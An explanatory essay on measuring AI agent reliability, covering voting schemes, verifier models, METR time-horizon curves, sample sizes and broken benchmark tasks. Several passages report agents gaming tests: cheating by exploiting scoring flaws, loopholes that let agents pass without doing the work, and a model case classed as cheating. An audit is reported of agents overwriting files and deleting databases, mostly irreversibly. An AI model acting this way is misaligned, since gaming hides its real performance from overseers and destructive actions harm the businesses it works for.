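MAKER gives each move to a fresh call of a language model. The call receives the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and it returns the next move and the new position. Its input leaves out the rest of the run, so earlier mistakes can't accumulate there. The system keeps sampling answers for the same move until one answer leads every other by k votes. It also discards any reply that is too long or in the wrong format, on the theory that such replies probably come from faulty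 reasoning. In the paper's data, replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with around one in a thousand for shorter ones.

Let p be the chance that a single reply is correct, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong replies agree with each other. If replies are independent and p is above one half, then:

chance that the vote is correct = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

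Requiring a lead of k votes raises the odds of success to the power k, which multiplies the log-odds by k. For the 90 percent agent, a lead of two votes turns odds of 9 to 1 into 81 to 1, or 98.8 percent, and takes 2.4 attempts on average.

The formula also shows why the method can handle a million moves. If each attempt at a move is right 99.9 percent of the time, a system that tried each move only once would almost never finish. Requiring a lead of two votes would raise the chance of finishing to about 35 percent, and a lead of three would raise it to 99.9 percent. Each additional vote required cuts the error rate per move about a thousandfold, so a puzzle a thousand times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, and the total computation grows in proportion to s × ln(s).

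That holds only if the steps stay small. If one call handles many moves, two replies agree only when every move matches, so the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call. At 90 percent reliability per move, giving each call 100 moves would make the job tens of thousands of times more expensive.

Meyerson and colleagues ran MAKER with a lead of three votes and GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason before answering. It solved the puzzle without an error. This shows that a weak model can do very long work, but the puzzle suits the method in nearly every respect. The prompt contains the strategy, so no call has to plan anything. All the moves are about equally hard, and a few lines of text describe everything a call needs to know. Two answers are either identical or different, so counting votes is easy. The researchers could also measure p beforehand, because they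 knew the correct move at every step.

Even here, the errors were not fully independent. The first two votes were both wrong on more moves than expected, and discarding suspicious replies removed only some of these cases. One move took 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong replies for that move, the model had read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end, so it took disk 14 to be on top instead of disk 2. If the model had been slightly more likely to misread the list this way, the run would have failed.

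Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution, which they tested, from insight, which includes working out what the steps should be. In a preliminary experiment, a version of the system broke multiplication problems into smaller parts by itself. It solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95 percent of those with six-digit numbers. That is a step towards more general use, but multiplication still has small parts and exact answers, unlike deciding whether a supplier's explanation for a late delivery is acceptable.

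### How good are the checkers?

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that if a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, extra attempts make a vote among them increasingly certain to fail, even as they raise the chance that at least one is right. Picking out a correct attempt requires a way to recognise correct work.

Rahman and colleagues trained a small model for this, called Scout, on the runs in which people had labeled the agents' mistakes. The agent attempts a task several times, Scout scores the finished runs, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The results varied a lot between benchmarks:

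| Benchmark | Runs per task | One run | Best run chosen by Scout | Cut in failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 5 | 81.8% | 90.2% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 3 | 75.6% | 78.0% | 10% |
| BixBench (biological data analysis) | 16 | 50.1% | 53.2% | 6% |

Going from 90 to 97 percent means cutting failures by 70 percent, which is more than Scout achieved anywhere. The Terminal-Bench gain is still large for such a small addition, though it amounts to only seven or eight more of the 89 tasks solved. Most of Scout's training runs came from terminal work and none from biology, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the gap between its gains in the two areas. Much larger general-purpose models were worse at choosing among runs. On Terminal-Bench, choosing with Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 84.3 percent, and choosing with Gemini 3.0 Flash gave 80.9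 percent, slightly worse than picking a run at random.

Correcting a failed run is easier if the checker can locate the mistake, because otherwise the system has to redo the whole run, including the parts that were fine. Of six leading models, the best found the exact first mistake in 26.8 percent of failed software runs and 32.3 percent of failed terminal runs. On the much shorter BixBench runs, the best model found it in 63 percent.

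False alarms are the other problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 71 percent of the failed software runs, close to the rate of the 70 percent checker in the worked example. But about 40 percent of the runs it flagged were fine, which means it raised a false alarm on 48 percent of the good runs. Suppose the invoice company used a checker with these rates and had the agent redo everything it flagged. The checker would miss 29 of the 100 wrong invoices, and 7 of the 71 it caught would come out wrong again. It would also send back 435 correct invoices, and the agent would get about 44 of them wrong the second time. The company would redo about half of its invoices and end up with 80 wrong ones, a success rate of 92 percent.

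It would do better to repeat each invoice until the checker passes it. Each pass multiplies the odds of success by a simple ratio:

improvement in odds = share of right work passed / share of wrong work passed

For this checker, the ratio is 52 to 29, or about 1.8. That raises reliability from 90 to 94 percent, with an average of two attempts per invoice, if each new attempt is independent of the earlier ones. Reaching 97 percent takes a ratio of 3.6. A strict checker can achieve that even if it rejects a lot of good work, but this is practical only if attempts are cheap enough.

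A checker built on a similar model may also miss the same errors as the agent. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated weaker models, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. The effect was often stronger for models from the same company.

Both methods depend on failed attempts doing no harm. An agent can draft a payment five times but should send it only once. In their safety audit, Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, such as overwriting files and deleting databases. Three quarters of them were irreversible, and a simple keyword scan would have missed 77 percent. Repeated attempts therefore need to run on a copy of the company's records.

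### Work that an agent can check for itself

Software can often be checked with inexpensive tests that a program either passes or fails, and these tests don't share the model's blind spots. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates that on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to verify and need few new ideas, time horizons at 50 percent success are about 20 times longer than on METR's set of tasks. He had expected a factor of about four and considers more than 100 plausible. He put the horizon on such tasks at between a month and several years as of March 2026.

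His explanation is that the AI can write a set of tests and then spend a very long time improving its program against them. Bad decisions usually don't ruin the program, because a test will expose them. He thinks it matters a great deal that the AI can run the check itself while working. In his view, tasks that only the developer can check, during training, are much closer to hard-to-check tasks than to tasks the AI can check itself.

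The factor of 20 is one researcher's judgement, based largely on his own experiments and a few public demonstrations, and it applies to 50 percent success. For the end of 2026, Greenblatt expected a horizon of years to decades at 50 percent success, but only hours or days at 90 percent. Even with very good feedback, the AI evidently fails to finish many tasks correctly.

A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* objected that these projects are also unusually easy to divide up. A large team could probably finish one by taking one failing test at a time, even if each person worked on it for only a few days. The commenter therefore put the true horizon closer to a few days or a week, and expected a huge number of mistakes in anything the tests don't cover. Greenblatt broadly agreed, so it is unclear how much of the factor of 20 comes from checking and how much from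 easy division.

More systematic evidence comes from MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an AI must rebuild an existing program without access to its source code. According to Epoch AI, the AI can run the original program without limit to compare outputs, and it can check its own version against all but about a third of the tests, which stay hidden. An attempt succeeds only if it passes every test. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics program in 14 hours for $251, a job that Epoch AI thinks would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The original code may have been in the model's training data, which could have inflated the result.

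Long self-checking runs can also be expensive. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task* reports that the 19-day run cost $2,600. The best model at the time solved 56 percent of the benchmark, and every model failed on the most complex programs.

### Which work gains most

A checker that removes 70 percent of errors reduces the failure rate as much as 1.74 halvings would. If a model's failures halved once a year, the company would reach 97 percent with the checker about 21 months before the model did alone. But a forecaster can't just subtract 21 months from every projected date. Many agents already run tests and retry during the benchmarks used to measure the trend, so the measured rate already includes part of the gain. The checker's catch rate may also change as the agent improves, since the remaining errors are likely to be harder to spot.

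The largest gains should come in work that divides into small steps with exact answers, where a test independent of the model can reject mistakes and a failed attempt has minor consequences. Much programming fits this description, and so do parts of the invoice job, where the accounting system can confirm that the quantities match the purchase order and the figures add up. Checking and repeating help less with budget codes and disputed deliveries, because three attempts may well misread the situation in the same way and no database holds the right answer. If most of the agent's 100 daily errors are of that kind, reliability will stay close to 90 percent however many checks the company adds to the other steps.

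## How does success fall as tasks get longer?

An agent that gets 97 percent of 15-minute invoices right will probably do worse on a year-end reconciliation that takes a clerk a week. The success-length curve gives the agent's success rate at every task length. METR's 50 and 80 percent time horizons are points on such curves. A company that needs 97 percent has to look at much shorter tasks, where the estimated success rate depends heavily on the type of curve used.

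### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by timing people. The task set it used for most of 2026, until an update in November, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person from a second to about 30 hours. METR hires professionals with an average of five years' experience, gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The task length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so one very slow attempt counts for less than it would in an ordinary average. If one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the task length is two hours, not two and a half. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR typically collects about four attempts per task, but 29 percent of the tasks have no usable timings and use an expert's value instead.

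METR times people who have not seen the project before, so it compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the project might finish the task much sooner.

Next, the AI attempts every task several times. The data METR analysed in March 2026 typically had eight attempts per task, while its later description of the process gives six. A program marks each attempt pass or fail. METR also searches the runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, and its reviewers decide whether to change the score.

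METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the task length, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely, separately for each AI. It gives a task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks, so that twenty variants of one problem don't dominate the result. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

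horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The term in brackets is the odds of failure, which are 1/4 at 80 percent reliability, 1/9 at 90 percent and about 1/32 at 97 percent. The formula converts the odds of failure that a company will accept into a fraction of the 50 percent horizon.

The formula works only if β is the slope per unit of the natural logarithm of task length. The log-odds version given earlier uses base-2 logarithms, as Nguyen and Fithian do. Multiplying a natural-log slope by 0.693 converts it to a base-2 slope, so 0.87 becomes 0.60. With that slope, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of success by 0.55.

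### The newest horizons

In March 2026 METR put the 50 percent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at just under 12 hours, after correcting a curve-fitting mistake. The correction lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95 percent confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the task set has few very long tasks and their lengths are more often guesses than those of shorter tasks. The estimate was still more than double the roughly five hours for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two and a half months before Opus 4.6.

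In May, METR added an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours on this set is unreliable. In June, it couldn't produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a case Metavert classifies as cheating by the model.

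METR's November update added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. If the report means tasks that models finish 50 percent of the time, the 50 percent horizon is about 40 hours. The worked example below uses h = 16 hours, the last figure from the older task set, but every horizon in it grows in proportion to h.

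### A constant risk of failure

The logistic curve is a convenient summary and doesn't come from a theory of why agents fail. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a curve that does have a simple mechanism behind it. Suppose an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of task length, however many minutes it has already got through. This risk is the hazard rate, and if it is constant, success decays like a radioactive substance:

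success rate = 2^(−t / h)

The 50 percent horizon is then a half-life. An agent with a half-life of 16 hours completes half of its 16-hour tasks, a quarter of its 32-hour tasks and an eighth of its 48-hour tasks. It has a 4.2 percent chance of failing in each hour of task length.

This is the formula for independent steps, pⁿ, with minutes in place of steps. A chain of steps that are each 97 percent reliable has a 50 percent chance of success after 22.8 steps, so an agent's 97 percent horizon is its half-life divided by 22.8. Like pⁿ, the curve assumes that an agent never repairs a mistake and that the risk of failure is the same in every minute of work.

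### A risk that falls during the task

The Weibull curve, which engineers and medical statisticians use for the lifetimes of machines and patients, drops the second assumption:

success rate = 2^(−(t / h)^κ)

The extra number, κ, is the shape parameter, which determines how the hazard changes over time. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. If κ is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a machine part that wears out. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. With a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours and a κ of 0.6, the agent has a 12 percent chance of failing in the first hour, but if it reaches the sixteenth hour, it has only a 2.6 percent chance of failing during that hour.

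METR includes this curve in its March 2026 note on modelling choices and refers readers to Gus Hamilton, who fitted it to METR's data in January. The shape value is below 1 for every model, at about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models, compared with 0.37 for the people METR timed. Larger and more capable models have a lower hazard overall, but their shape values are not consistently closer to the human one. On this evidence, progress has made failure rarer without changing how the risk is spread over a task.

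METR's data record only whether an attempt passed, not when it went wrong. The falling hazard is inferred by comparing short tasks with long ones, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce it even if no agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task. The data therefore don't show that agents settle into a task and correct their mistakes, or that people do so even more.

Suppose half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of four hours, and half are easy, with a half-life of 64 hours. The hazard is constant within each group. In the first hour, 8.5 percent of all attempts fail. By the sixteenth hour, nearly all the surviving attempts are on easy tasks, and 2.3 percent of surviving attempts fail during that hour. Someone who saw only the combined results would conclude that the hourly risk falls by almost three quarters.

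METR's data contain a mixture of this kind. Nguyen and Fithian looked at repeated attempts by the same AI at the same task. If a task's length were all that mattered, the attempts would have all passed or all failed about 60 percent of the time. They did so 83 percent of the time, which means tasks of equal length differ a good deal in how hard they are for a given AI. Some of the fall in the hazard must therefore reflect differences between tasks, though it isn't clear how much.

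The shape for people also implies a failure rate on short tasks that is hard to believe. With a shape of 0.37, a person who completes half of all 16-hour tasks would fail 3 percent of 12-second tasks. METR cites research on human reliability that puts the failure rate on trivial tasks at 0.5 to 1 percent. The low value may reflect which long tasks the hired professionals had the skills or patience for more than how often people slip up on easy ones.

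The logistic curve and the Weibull curve fit METR's data about equally well. In Hamilton's comparison, each fit better for seven of the 14 models, and the logistic fit slightly better when all the models were analysed together. METR tested the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting its results, and the Weibull again did about as well as the standard logistic. Ord has since revised his view and now favours a falling hazard.

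The logistic curve has a falling hazard whenever its slope is 1 or less. For the agent with a 16-hour horizon and a slope of 0.87, the chance of failing is 8.2 percent in the first hour and 2.7 percent in the sixteenth, if it hasn't already failed. So METR's standard method is closer to the Weibull than to Ord's original proposal, at least for slopes of that size.

### From a 16-hour horizon to 97 percent

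The three curves can agree exactly on the 50 percent horizon and still disagree about reliable work. These are the task lengths at which an agent with a 16-hour horizon reaches each success rate, in minutes:

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic, slope 0.87 | Weibull, shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 960 | 960 | 960 |
| 80% | 309 | 195 | 145 |
| 90% | 146 | 77 | 42 |
| 97% | 42 | 18 | 5 |

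The longest estimate is about twice the shortest at 80 percent reliability and eight times the shortest at 97 percent. An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take an engineer two days might be 97 percent reliable on tasks that take most of an hour, or only on tasks that take five minutes. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, all the figures are two and a half times as large, so the 97 percent horizon is between 13 minutes and an hour and three quarters.

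The order reverses for tasks longer than the 50 percent horizon. The agent with the 16-hour horizon would succeed on 18 percent of 40-hour tasks under a constant hazard, 31 percent under the logistic curve and 30 percent under the Weibull. A curve that falls early has to flatten later to pass through the same midpoint, so an agent with disappointing results on short tasks may do surprisingly well on very long ones.

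Suppose the invoice agent had this 16-hour horizon for invoice work, where each invoice has a task length of 15 minutes. The agent would get 11 of the day's 1,000 invoices wrong under a constant hazard, 26 under the logistic curve, and 56 under the Weibull. It would beat the 97 percent threshold comfortably in the first case and narrowly in the second, but miss it in the third.

The curves also imply different amounts of progress between 90 and 97 percent reliability. An agent that is 90 percent reliable on a task of fixed length reaches 97 percent once its 50 percent horizon has grown 3.5-fold under a constant hazard, 4.4-fold under this logistic curve, or 7.9-fold under the Weibull. The time this takes depends on how quickly the horizon doubles.

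A horizon measured on METR's tasks is unlikely to apply directly to invoices. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, and it has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Mertens and colleagues found that on everyday text-based work, success falls much more gradually with task length than it does on METR's tasks.

Even in software companies, the horizon for real work may be far shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons at 80 percent success. Those extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reports for its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap could come from the extrapolation, which estimates METR horizons from scores on a general index of AI capabilities. But Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also found its models weaker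 on tasks set by its employees than on METR's original tasks.

### Failures on easy tasks

The slope of 0.87 in the example matters as much as the choice of curve. METR's figures for Opus 4.6, a 50 percent horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes, imply a much lower slope of 0.59. With that slope, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would reach 90 percent only on tasks of up to 24 minutes, and 97 percent only on tasks of less than three minutes, which is even shorter than the Weibull estimate.

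METR's note attributes such shallow slopes partly to failures on tasks that should be trivial. The fitting method penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. If the curve gives an agent a 99.9 percent chance of success on a very short task and the agent fails, the penalty is about ten times as large as for a failure on a task with even odds. A shallower curve can reduce these penalties by lowering the predicted success on short tasks, but it also raises the predicted success on long ones. The 80 percent horizon then comes out too short and the 50 percent horizon too long.

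To see how large the effect is, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. An agent with those results would be strictly better, but its estimated 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. A few failures on the easiest tasks had shifted the estimate for tasks that take a person more than a day.

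A simple alternative is to give all the models the same slope. For Opus 4.6, this lowers the 50 percent horizon to about eight hours 20 minutes and raises the 80 percent horizon to about 96 minutes, which implies a slope of 0.84. By the same formula, its 97 percent horizon rises from about two minutes to about eight. Of the methods METR compared, this one made the best predictions for tasks it had not been fitted to, and Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope beat separate slopes on nearly every measure. These results are a good reason to prefer a slope near 0.87 to one near 0.59, although none of the tests examined 97 percent specifically.

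Other reasonable methods move the estimates in the same direction. METR tried curves with thicker tails, methods that are less sensitive to single failures, and several methods that let the data determine the curve's shape. For recent models, these alternatives lowered the 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent and raised the 80 percent horizon by up to 100 percent. Most of the results stayed within METR's published confidence intervals, but mainly because those intervals are wide.

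Failures on easy tasks matter because a supervisor has to deal with them. One of METR's alternatives multiplies the success rate by 0.995 at every length, so that an agent has at least a 0.5 percent chance of failing even a trivial task. In the worked example, this would lower the 97 percent horizon from 18 minutes to about 14. If an agent failed 4 percent of even the simplest tasks, perhaps because it sometimes misread its instructions, it would have no 97 percent horizon, though its 50 percent horizon could keep doubling.

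### How accurate are the task lengths?

All of these curves treat task lengths as exact. METR estimates that 80 percent of single timings by its hired professionals are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Averaging several timings reduces the error, but many tasks have only one timing or none.

These errors flatten the measured curve. If METR lists a task at 20 minutes when it really takes two hours, an agent's failure on it counts as a failure on a short task and lowers measured success at the high-reliability end. The longest listed tasks are likely to be overestimates, because a large overestimate can put a task among the longest. METR estimates that exact lengths would lower the leading models' 50 percent horizons by roughly 30 percent and raise their 80 percent horizons by perhaps 20 percent. It can't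 rule out a 60 percent reduction in the 50 percent horizons, or no change in either horizon.

A different correction raises 50 percent horizons. METR's task lengths leave out failed human attempts, which suggest that a task is harder than the successful times indicate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, finds that counting them raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The same analysis finds that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

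The choice of tasks probably matters more than any of this. METR considers it the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. When METR left out the roughly 15 percent of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a handful of machine learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. METR found no sign that the model had memorised them and thinks the high scores are legitimate.

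Nguyen and Fithian found a further problem at the task lengths that matter most for 97 percent reliability. They used which AIs passed each task to estimate its difficulty for AIs, then compared that with the time people need. Difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length over most of the range, but it hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes. For an AI, a 25-minute task in METR's set is on average only slightly harder than a three-minute one.

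Two of the three 97 percent horizons in the worked example, 5 and 18 minutes, lie in this flat stretch. If success barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes, a small error in the measured success rate can move the 97 percent horizon from one end of the stretch to the other. For the strongest models, Nguyen and Fithian's curves predict nearly the same success rates as the ordinary logistic, but the horizons can still differ widely where the curves are almost flat.

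### Do high-reliability horizons follow the same trend?

METR doesn't report horizons above 80 percent. It explains that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take many more tasks, and that they would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and hard to time people on. A few broken tasks could also distort the result. If two of 100 tasks have a faulty scoring program, an agent that never makes a mistake will appear only 98 percent reliable.

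The paper predicts that horizons at higher success rates will grow at a similar pace, because the trends at 50 and 80 percent have been very similar. The 97 percent horizon could double as often as the 50 percent horizon and still be only a small fraction of its length.

However, the 80 percent trend is not separate evidence, as METR (2026) pointed out in a January note on the limits of time horizons. The logistic curve has only two adjustable numbers, so its top and bottom can't be fitted separately. If a new model improves only on very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes shallower and the 80 percent horizon can fall, even though the model is no worse at anything. In the note, METR calls the 80 percent horizon "kind of an afterthought/robustness check".

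Using one slope for all models fixes the ratios between their horizons. At a slope of 0.87, every model's 80 percent horizon is about a fifth of its 50 percent horizon, and its 97 percent horizon is about one fifty-fourth. All three therefore have to double together, whatever happens to failures on easy tasks. Better predictions from a shared slope are some evidence that slopes don't differ much between models. They are weaker evidence about 97 percent, because most of the information comes from success rates in the middle of the range.

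The Weibull results give METR's expectation some support. If the shape stays constant as models improve, horizons at every success rate grow by the same factor, as they do under a shared slope. But the shape estimates are rough, especially for older models that failed almost everything, and they come from the same tasks.

If agents keep failing a fixed share of trivial tasks, the 97 percent horizon will fall behind the 50 percent horizon. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found could have the opposite effect for a while. They point out that going from three minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A 97 percent horizon that is now a few minutes long might therefore rise quickly to half an hour and then slow down, even if the underlying pace of progress stayed the same.

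A similar trend is still a sensible default, since nothing in the data contradicts it. The growth rate is also more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. The one possible exception is that the doubling time could also be wrong if METR assigned its stronger professionals to the harder tasks, and testing that would require data METR has not released. The present data can't confirm the trend at 97 percent. That would take many short tasks with sound scoring, enough to distinguish an agent that fails 3 percent of the time from one that fails 10 percent of the time.

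## Can present tests tell 90 percent from 97 percent?

Suppose the invoice company tests an agent on 100 invoices and it gets 97 right. The 95 percent confidence interval for the agent's true success rate, meaning its rate over a very large number of similar invoices, runs from about 91.5 to 99.0 percent. For an agent that got 90 right, the interval runs from 82.6 to 94.5 percent. A true rate of 93 percent is compatible with either result.

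### How many trials does it take?

The company can show that an agent is at least 97 percent reliable by looking for an unbroken run of successes that a worse agent would be unlikely to produce. An agent at exactly 97 percent gets n invoices right in a row with probability 0.97ⁿ, which drops below 5 percent at n = 99. Allowing one failure raises the requirement to 157 invoices, and allowing two raises it to 208. The company has to choose one of these rules in advance, because extending the test after every failure gives a poor agent extra chances to pass.

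This is a demanding test. An agent that really is 97 percent reliable would process all 99 invoices without an error only 5 percent of the time, and even a 99 percent reliable agent would succeed only 37 percent of the time.

Telling 97 percent from 90 is easier. If a test uses 130 invoices and allows up to seven failures, an agent at 97 percent passes 96 percent of the time and an agent at 90 percent passes 5 percent of the time. But an agent at 94 percent passes about half the time, so a pass mostly rules out 90 percent and doesn't establish 97. The company would need about 1,100 invoices to estimate a rate near 97 percent to within one percentage point. That is slightly more than a day's work for the agent, and somebody would have to know the right result for each invoice.

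Current agent tests may be large enough to tell 90 percent from 97. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* includes a set of multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting, on which the model Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5 percent, plus or minus 4.7 points. Chance variation shrinks as success rates approach 100 percent. If the margin reflects only chance variation, it would be about 3.3 points for an agent at 90 percent and 1.9 points for one at 97, which is narrow enough to tell them apart. The bigger obstacles are what the trials consist of and how they are scored.

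### Why repeats count for less

All of these numbers assume independent trials, and many tests reach a large number of runs by giving an agent the same tasks several times. Take a stream of invoices in which the agent always gets 85 percent right, and gets each of the other 15 percent right one time in three. Its average success rate is 90 percent. The company picks 100 of these invoices at random and runs each one eight times. It now has 800 results, but most of the repeats only confirm what the first run showed. Their worth in independent trials is:

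effective trials = tasks × runs / (1 + (runs − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same task. It is zero if the two runs are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and one if they always have the same result. Kohli's formula for the effective number of votes has the same form. In this example ρ is 0.63, so the 800 runs give as much information as about 148 independent trials, and repeating the same tasks more times could never raise that above 159. The company would learn more about the average from running 200 different invoices once each.

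In an extreme case, an agent might pass all 1,000 runs of a test that repeats 40 short tasks 25 times each. That could mean the agent almost never fails, or only that nothing in those 40 tasks happens to make it fail.

Different tasks can overlap too. Twenty invoices from one supplier share a layout, and an agent that misreads one will probably misread the others. METR accounts for this in its confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of task families, tasks and runs from its results and recalculating the time horizon for each sample. The intervals are wide partly because they cover how the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that when METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, the estimated horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. The models had not changed,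 and rerunning them on the old tasks could not have shown how much the estimates depended on which tasks were chosen.

### Broken tasks and wrong answer keys

More trials don't help if the test itself is faulty. Some tasks have a wrong answer key, leave out information that the agent needs, or come with a scoring program that rejects good work. If the agent fails all of these, its score is:

score = true success rate × (1 − share of broken tasks)

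If 3 percent of a test's tasks are broken, a perfect agent scores 97 percent, and if 7 percent are broken, one that is 97 percent reliable scores about 90 percent. A larger test with the same share of broken tasks narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct this error.

Tests often have this many faults. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked 15 well-known tests of mathematics, logic, reading and similar skills. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They then corrected errors in the answer key and removed questions that made no sense. One faulty arithmetic problem begins with ten stalls of cows and then divides some new cows among "the twenty stalls".

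About 5 percent of the questions in GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, turned out to be faulty. Leading models were scoring about 95 percent on it, so faulty questions were about as common as wrong answers. In the reading tests, up to 30 percent of questions had problems, mostly because they were too open-ended for an answer key to list every acceptable reply. These figures are minimums, since the method misses any question on which all the models agreed with a wrong answer key.

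Some of the remaining failures were real mistakes by the models, though developers had often treated them all as noise. On most of the cleaned tests, no model got everything right. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first event more than 85 percent of the time. These models were from January 2025, and newer ones may well answer such questions correctly. The finding about the tests is less likely to be out of date. A score of 95 percent could hide a systematic weakness that nobody could see until someone had cleaned up the questions.

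Later audits have found similar problems in newer and more widely used tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular programming test, are broken. An agent that failed all of those and solved everything else would score about 70 percent. OpenAI had already found design problems and contamination in SWE-bench Verified, one of the tests used to evaluate Scout. Contamination means that test material has entered a model's training data, which raises the model's scores. A test can have both broken tasks and contamination, so its published scores may be too low for one model and too high for another.

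Multiple-choice questions are easier for test makers to get right, but even their error rate matters at this level. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study of MMLU, a long-established test of academic knowledge. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models on 5,406 questions, and 63 of the 69 disputed answer keys proved wrong. Those 63 are 1.2 percent of the questions, which would use up more than a third of the 3 percent of failures allowed to an agent at 97 percent.

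Epoch AI has begun to audit tests routinely, as Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in early October. Two weeks later, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on eight more tests. One was sound, three were flawed, and too little information had been published about the other four to reach a verdict.

METR's tasks are better documented than most, but they also needed repairs. In the January update, METR removed 15 tasks and rewrote the definitions of 40 others, together almost a third of the original 170, usually because of confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let an agent pass without doing the work. Some of these tasks were usable before the update, and the set presumably has fewer faults now. But a test is of little use for measuring an agent at 97 percent reliability unless its fault rate is well below 3 percent.

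Ryan Greenblatt guesses that METR's tasks have enough faults and ambiguities to make any reading of 95 percent or more meaningless, though readings at 80 percent probably do mean something. He would first measure how well experts do when they keep testing their work until they are very confident in it, which people don't usually do. If careful experts reached only 94 percent on some set of tasks, an agent at 93 percent would be close to the best possible score, and 97 percent would be out of reach. For this reason Greenblatt expects trends at 95 percent to understate AI progress. Fitting a smooth curve to the results doesn't solve this, because broken tasks pull the curve down too.

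Researchers also tend to stop using a test just where the move from 90 to 97 percent begins. Vendrow and colleagues describe a typical life cycle in which models mostly fail a new test, scores climb until they level off at around 90 to 95 percent, and the field declares the test "saturated" and moves on to something harder. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that even the enlarged task set is nearly saturated and that stronger models will require longer tasks. Longer tasks are the right choice for tracking a 50 percent horizon, but they don't help with an estimate at 97 percent.

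Some activities can be measured cleanly enough to tell 90 percent from 97 percent. Epoch AI has models play the video game Slay the Spire, in which every run has a new random sequence of events and ends in a clear win or loss. A tester can run the game as often as the budget allows. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra wins 98 percent of runs at the base difficulty and 17 percent at the hardest.

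For invoices, the company could use Vendrow and colleagues' method and recheck only those on which the agent and the company's records disagree. If the agent is wrong on 3 percent of invoices and the records are wrong on 2 percent, about 49 of 1,000 will need rechecking, which will raise the agent's measured score from 95 percent to about 97. One or two clerks could do this in an afternoon. The method won't catch an invoice that the agent and the original bookkeeper got wrong in the same way.

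### What an average hides

An average of 90 percent can describe agents that behave very differently when they repeat their work:

| Agent | Average success | All 8 runs pass | At least 1 of 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every invoice succeeds 90% of the time | 90% | 43% | almost 100% |
| 85% always succeed, 15% succeed one time in three | 90% | 85% | 99.4% |
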